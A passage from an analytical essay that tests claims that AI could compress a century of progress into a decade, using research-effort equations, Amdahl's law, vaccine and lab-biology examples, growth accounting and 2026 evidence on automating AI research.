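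2. To keep up that pace, effort must then grow by 40 per cent a year instead of 4, because ideas now become harder to find ten times as fast. Over ten years that is 1.4^10, or about 29 times.

Multiplying the two gives about 620, hence their figure of at least 600 times today's research effort by the end of the decade.

A rough check gives a similar answer. In an ordinary century, 4 per cent annual growth multiplies effort by about 50. Doing the same work in a tenth of the time takes roughly ten times as much effort at each point, so effort must grow about 500-fold in all. Allowing for duplicated work raises the ten to 21.5 and the total to nearly 1,100. This is higher than 620 because 4 per cent compounded a hundred times is more than 40 per cent compounded ten times. MacAskill and Moorhouse later round the requirement up to 1,000.

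They think AI could supply far more than this. Their conservative scenario begins when AI systems together do as much research as all human researchers. Training runs then stop growing for lack of electricity, but each year algorithms become 2.5 times as efficient and the computing power available to run AI doubles. AI research effort therefore grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. According to their equation, this would produce more than 300 years of progress.

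The assumption that computing power will grow a thousandfold seems generous, since electricity is already too scarce for larger training runs. Even without that growth, better algorithms would multiply research effort by 2.5^10, or nearly 10,000. If systems of this kind arrive, a shortage of research effort is therefore unlikely to limit progress. It is less certain that the equation would still hold, because worldwide research effort grew only about 20-fold between 1930 and 2020, and the scenario applies the equation to a ten-million-fold increase.

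### What thinking cannot replace

The simple equation leaves out the laboratories, equipment and experiments that research needs in addition to thought. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore raise the required increase in effort from 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold.

A footnote gives a version of the equation behind this allowance. Thinking has a weight of 0.7, which is roughly labour's share of American research spending, and physical inputs have a weight of 0.3. If physical inputs don't grow, thinking must rise 80-fold at the start and then by 57 per cent a year. Over ten years, that multiplies thinking by 80 × 1.57^10, or roughly 7,000, which is consistent with the allowance.

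However, this version assumes that enough thinking can always make up for a fixed number of laboratories. In another footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse try a harsher assumption, which they credit to the economist Phil Trammell. Researchers first do the tasks that are easy to share out, so each tenfold increase in effort adds only the same fixed amount to the growth rate. Ten million times the effort would then raise growth from 1.5 per cent a year to 19.6 per cent, a 13-fold increase. This calculation leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and they concede that once it is included, "the case no longer seems clear".

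So the result depends heavily on how well thinking can substitute for experiments. Past data can't settle this, because no field has ever had a thousand times as many thinkers as its laboratories could keep busy.

### From single technologies to many at once

The histories of ammonia, the transistor and dwarf wheat each cover one technology over several decades. The claim that AI could compress decades of progress is about many technologies advancing together, and we can't infer from any of these cases how fast that could happen.

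MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the years from 1925 to 2025 compressed into a single decade. People land on the Moon in mid-1929. The Manhattan Project begins in October 1926, and the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. They argue that governments would make worse decisions at this speed.

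The exercise also shows how much of a century's progress consists of building things. The Manhattan Project would have had three months to build and run the plants that made its uranium and plutonium. The exercise's list of the century's technologies includes synthetic fertiliser, but BASF was already making synthetic ammonia in 1913. Progress after 1925 came from companies building many more plants and breeders developing crops that could use the extra nitrogen. More chemists would have done little to speed up the construction of those plants.

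Accelerating all technologies together would remove some delays, because technologies depend on one another. High-pressure steam needed strong boilers, so it could have come into use sooner if boiler-making had sped up too. But a single technology can improve rapidly without speeding up the others. The number of transistors on a chip rose about 3-million-fold between 1971 and 2014, yet American output per hour of work grew more slowly in that period than in the previous quarter-century.

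History does not set an upper limit on the speed of progress either. Nobody has ever increased the world's research effort a thousandfold in ten years, so the fact that no past decade produced a century's worth of progress is only weak evidence that such a decade is impossible.

### How one slow stage limits the whole

Computer engineers use a simple formula, known as Amdahl's law, to work out how much faster a job becomes when only part of it speeds up:

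speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the accelerated part, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. The rest of the job takes as long as before.

| Share of the time accelerated | Speed-up if that part is 10 times faster | Speed-up if that part is instant |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

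A tenfold speed-up therefore requires acceleration of at least 90 per cent of the original time, even if the accelerated part becomes instant.

Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine took 342 days from the publication of the genome to authorisation. Design took 0.6 per cent of that time, so instant design would have made the whole process 1.006 times as fast. If AI had also produced and checked the first doses instantly, the process would have been 1.23 times as fast, because trials and authorisation took the other 81 per cent. A tenfold speed-up would have required finishing in 34 days, but the regulator wanted about two months of safety data after the second dose.

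Amodei argues that regulators should have approved the mRNA vaccines in about two months. Even if design and manufacturing had been instant, approval in two months would have been less than six times as fast as the actual process, and most of the gain would have come from changing the trials rather than from better science.

### Replies to the formula

Defenders of the compression claim can reasonably reply that the COVID-19 vaccines are a demanding baseline, since most drugs take more than ten years to develop. If AI let ordinary drugs be developed as quickly as those vaccines were, that would already be a tenfold speed-up.

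Amodei thinks this is realistic because many trials are slow due to drugs that barely work. A typical cancer drug extends life by a few months, so researchers need a large trial to distinguish its effect from chance. Moderna's result, 11 cases against 185, was obvious much sooner. But that trial also ended early because so many volunteers were exposed to the virus. Alzheimer's disease develops over decades, so a trial of a drug to prevent it would take a long time however well the drug worked. Amodei accepts a version of this limit for ageing. He expects human lifespan to double but notes that nobody may be able to confirm it within the 5 to 10 years.

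The formula also measures how soon one project finishes, while progress depends on how many finish each year. With ten times as many teams, medicine could produce ten times as many drugs a year without developing any of them faster. But if each project takes ten years, none of the extra drugs would arrive until the 5 to 10 years of the forecast were over. Parallel work can compress a century of progress into that period only if individual projects also become short. Amodei's estimate of about a year per drug would leave time for several rounds of projects, each building on the results of the one before.

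MacAskill and Moorhouse add that AI could make experiments more informative. If laboratories are scarce but AI can do plenty of thinking, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human work to choosing the best experiments and analysing the results. AI could also reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations.

In a reply to Amodei published by Asimov Press, Niko McCarty describes how far laboratories are from compressing decades of progress. Copying a piece of DNA and putting it into cells, which almost every experiment in molecular biology requires, takes up to a week. Human cells divide about once a day. Biologists can't reliably predict whether a plant gene will produce a working protein in a common bacterium, so they have to test each one. McCarty thinks many of these delays can be shortened. One bacterium from a salt marsh doubles in 9.4 minutes,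 compared with 20 minutes for the usual laboratory species. A 10 per cent improvement in a technique that everyone uses could save millions of hours of work a year.

He also quotes the biologist Sam Rodriques, whose laboratory spent six months finding out why a project kept failing. A chemical was leaking from a rubber gasket and interfering with the reaction. As with Bosch's burst tubes, the problem lay outside anything the researchers had planned to test. A faster thinker might have suspected the gasket sooner, but someone or something still had to notice an oily film in the dish.

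The last reply is that the formula applies to stages that follow one another, while different fields advance side by side. If half of all fields moved 20 times as fast and the other half did not change, the average speed would be 10.5 times the old one. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that a century's worth of development could happen in a decade without any progress in medicine, if fields such as mathematics and computer science advanced enough.

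That makes their claim easier to satisfy than Amodei's, and less valuable to a patient. They also acknowledge that such an average does not translate directly into economic growth. A sector that becomes very productive can shrink as a share of the economy, because people don't buy ten times as much of something when it becomes cheap.

### Research and economic growth

Erdil and Barnett, writing for Epoch AI, estimate that research accounts for about a fifth of the growth in American output per hour (0.4 of 1.9 percentage points a year). Their estimate assumes that public research adds about as much to growth as private research does. Public research receives only about a quarter of research funding, but its results spread more widely. Erdil and Barnett cite a 2023 study by Fieldhouse and Mertens to argue that these two effects roughly cancel.

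The United States invests about $5 trillion a year in buildings and equipment and $1 trillion in private research, and the first contributes about five times as much to growth as the second. Companies spend about 20 times as much on all labour as on researchers. Erdil and Barnett conclude that AI will add most to the economy by doing ordinary work.

Their figures allow a test of the compression claim. Suppose AI makes research contribute ten times as much and changes nothing else. Growth would rise from 1.9 to 5.5 per cent a year, and output per hour would grow by 71 per cent in a decade instead of in about 28 years. That is a lot of progress, but less than a century's worth. Erdil and Barnett agree that fully automating research would probably add at least a few percentage points to growth.

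The estimate depends heavily on how much economic growth is credited to research. Economists separate the growth that more equipment and better-trained workers can explain from the growth they can't, and Erdil and Barnett credit research with half of the unexplained part. Crediting research with all of the unexplained part, 0.8 percentage points a year, would raise the estimate from 28 years to about 46. Crediting it with all growth, including growth from buying newly invented equipment, would raise it to more than 90. Erdil and Barnett accept that the data may understate research, but they doubt that it accounts for most of the unexplained growth, which varies between countries for many other reasons.

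Another objection is that AI will automate most ordinary jobs before it automates research. Erdil and Barnett expect this because scientists do so much physical and practical work. Their argument is persuasive for medical scientists but less so for people who develop AI. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI research may be among the first jobs to be automated, because it is mostly digital, has clear measures of success, and is the work AI companies know best. Research also tolerates mistakes better than surgery does, since one very good idea can make up for many bad ones.

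### How fast people adopt AI

Even if AI speeds up invention, people still have to adopt what it invents. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish the invention of new AI methods from the development of products and their adoption across the economy. They argue that methods can improve very quickly, but that product development and adoption have their own limits on how fast they can happen, so they expect large economic effects to take decades.

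One limit is safety. DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself to play chess better than any person in a few hours, because losing a practice game harms no one. Developers of self-driving cars used a similar cycle of practice and correction, but they needed more than two decades because they could not let the cars learn by crashing. Narayanan and Kapoor also describe a program from the company Epic for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned to rely partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which does not help a doctor who has not yet noticed the infection.

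Another limit is habit. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it was used in only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Much of an organisation's knowledge is also unwritten, so each has to work out for itself how to use the new tools.

Narayanan and Kapoor support their forecast with Paul David's history of electric motors, which took about 40 years to raise productivity. Other technologies spread faster. Iowa farmers went from 6 to 90 per cent hybrid maize in five years, and more than half the world's people received a COVID-19 vaccine within a year of the first dose in Britain. People adopted both quickly because they fitted into existing farms and clinics, whereas electric motors needed new factories. Amodei says that effective medicines usually do reach patients. That is truer of rich countries than of places like Afghanistan, where children still catch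 polio decades after the vaccine's invention.

Slow adoption is therefore a stronger reason to doubt that AI could compress a century of economic growth than to doubt that it could compress a century of medical discovery. It is also unclear how fast people will adopt a system that can do some of the reorganising that adoption requires.

### Evidence from 2026

If AI speeds up progress, software should be among the first fields to benefit, since programmers don't have to wait for cells to grow or patients to recover. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

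The speed-up formula predicts this when coding is only part of the job. If coding became 2.8 times as fast and releases became 1.3 times as frequent, coding must have taken about 36 per cent of the time. Even instant coding would then make releases only about 1.6 times as frequent, unless AI also took over other work, such as deciding what to build and testing it. The calculation is rough, because a 180 per cent increase is the top of the range and more activity does not necessarily mean faster work.

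AI companies are the most important case. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August 2026. If that work had previously taken 26 per cent of the time and now took none, research would be about 1.35 times as fast.

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. This was despite wide use of AI in its coding. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that the share of code changes with heavy AI involvement rose from about 44 per cent in April to 91 per cent in September, though people still had to guide or contribute to about 88 per cent of changes. Yet the laboratory's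 chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in an interview published on 29 November that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to develop its successors, was a major factor in its growing capabilities.

The two statements can both be true. The chip industry kept a steady pace for decades only because it kept adding researchers, and AI may likewise be sustaining progress at Google that would otherwise have slowed. Kavukcuoglu also spoke after Google had released four models in five weeks, which the October report could not cover. But frequent releases do not necessarily mean faster progress, and Google's parent company plans to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure this year, which could explain much of the improvement. The October report is the better evidence because it is based on measurements and its conclusion is less flattering.

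Epoch AI ran a more direct test by giving six AI models 11 tasks from its own work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarise the result as "not yet".

Chan and colleagues think the effect could grow suddenly once AI can do all of the research. Their argument depends on r, the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles when the research effort behind it doubles once. More efficient software lets a company run more AI researchers on the same computers. Progress therefore accelerates if r is above 1, because each round adds more researchers than the last, and fades if r is below 1. They cite Ho and Whitfill, who estimate r at between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. At those values, the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation, so what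 had been a year's progress would take about five weeks.

The calculation assumes that nothing else slows progress. But training a leading model can take three months or more, which is longer than two of these five-week "years". Chan and colleagues mention this problem and suggest that companies could keep improving one model after its initial training. They also say the evidence is mixed on whether AI researchers would run out of computing power for experiments, a shortage that Erdil and Barnett consider likely. In American manufacturing, labour and equipment are imperfect substitutes. If the same were true of thinking and computing in AI research, the acceleration would end before efficiency had improved tenfold.

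Fast progress in AI would not automatically lead to fast progress in other technologies. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that even systems far better than people at everything might not speed up technology much, because experiments, regulation and obtaining special materials all take time.

### What narrow AI alone could compress

Narrow AI has already compressed decades of work on protein structures. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that laboratories would have needed 80 years and 300 billion hours of research to find as many structures as AlphaFold predicted in a year. Nobody would have paid for most of that research, so the benefit is much smaller than those figures suggest.

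A hypothetical project shows where narrow and general AI would differ. Suppose a new treatment takes ten years to develop. Researchers spend five years on routine tasks that specialised tools could do, two on judgement, such as choosing the problem and working out why things failed, and three waiting for experiments and trials. Suppose also that AI instantly completes any work it takes over, and that a good simulator could replace two of the three years of waiting.

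| Who does the work | Routine tasks | Judgement | Waiting | Total years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People today | 5 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| People with narrow tools | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| General AI | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| People with narrow tools and a simulator | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| General AI with a simulator | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With these numbers, people with narrow tools and the simulator, which would itself be narrow AI, work as fast as general AI without the simulator. The project becomes ten times as fast only with both general AI and the simulator. Amodei would probably agree that both matter, because the first item on his list of possible discoveries is better specialised tools like AlphaFold, which general AI would help to build. But biologists do not yet have the data to build a reliable simulated cell.

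MacAskill and Moorhouse's equation can also be used to estimate how much narrow tools would have to raise researchers' productivity. If the number of human researchers keeps growing by 4 per cent a year, there will be about 1.5 times as many in a decade. To reach 620 times today's research effort, tools would have to make each of them more than 400 times as productive. Fitting twenty years of progress into ten would require much less. Research effort would have to start at 2.5 times today's level and grow by 8 per cent a year, reaching about 5.4 times today's level by the end of the decade. Each researcher would then have to be about 3.7 times as productive.

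Even if AlphaFold caused all of the 1.4-fold difference in output between its users and other structural biologists, a 3.7-fold gain would require several equally good tools in the same field, each speeding up a different part of the work. That seems possible in fields with plenty of data and quick ways to check an answer. A 400-fold gain does not seem possible, because people would still have to choose the problems and work out what went wrong, and they would have very little time for each result.
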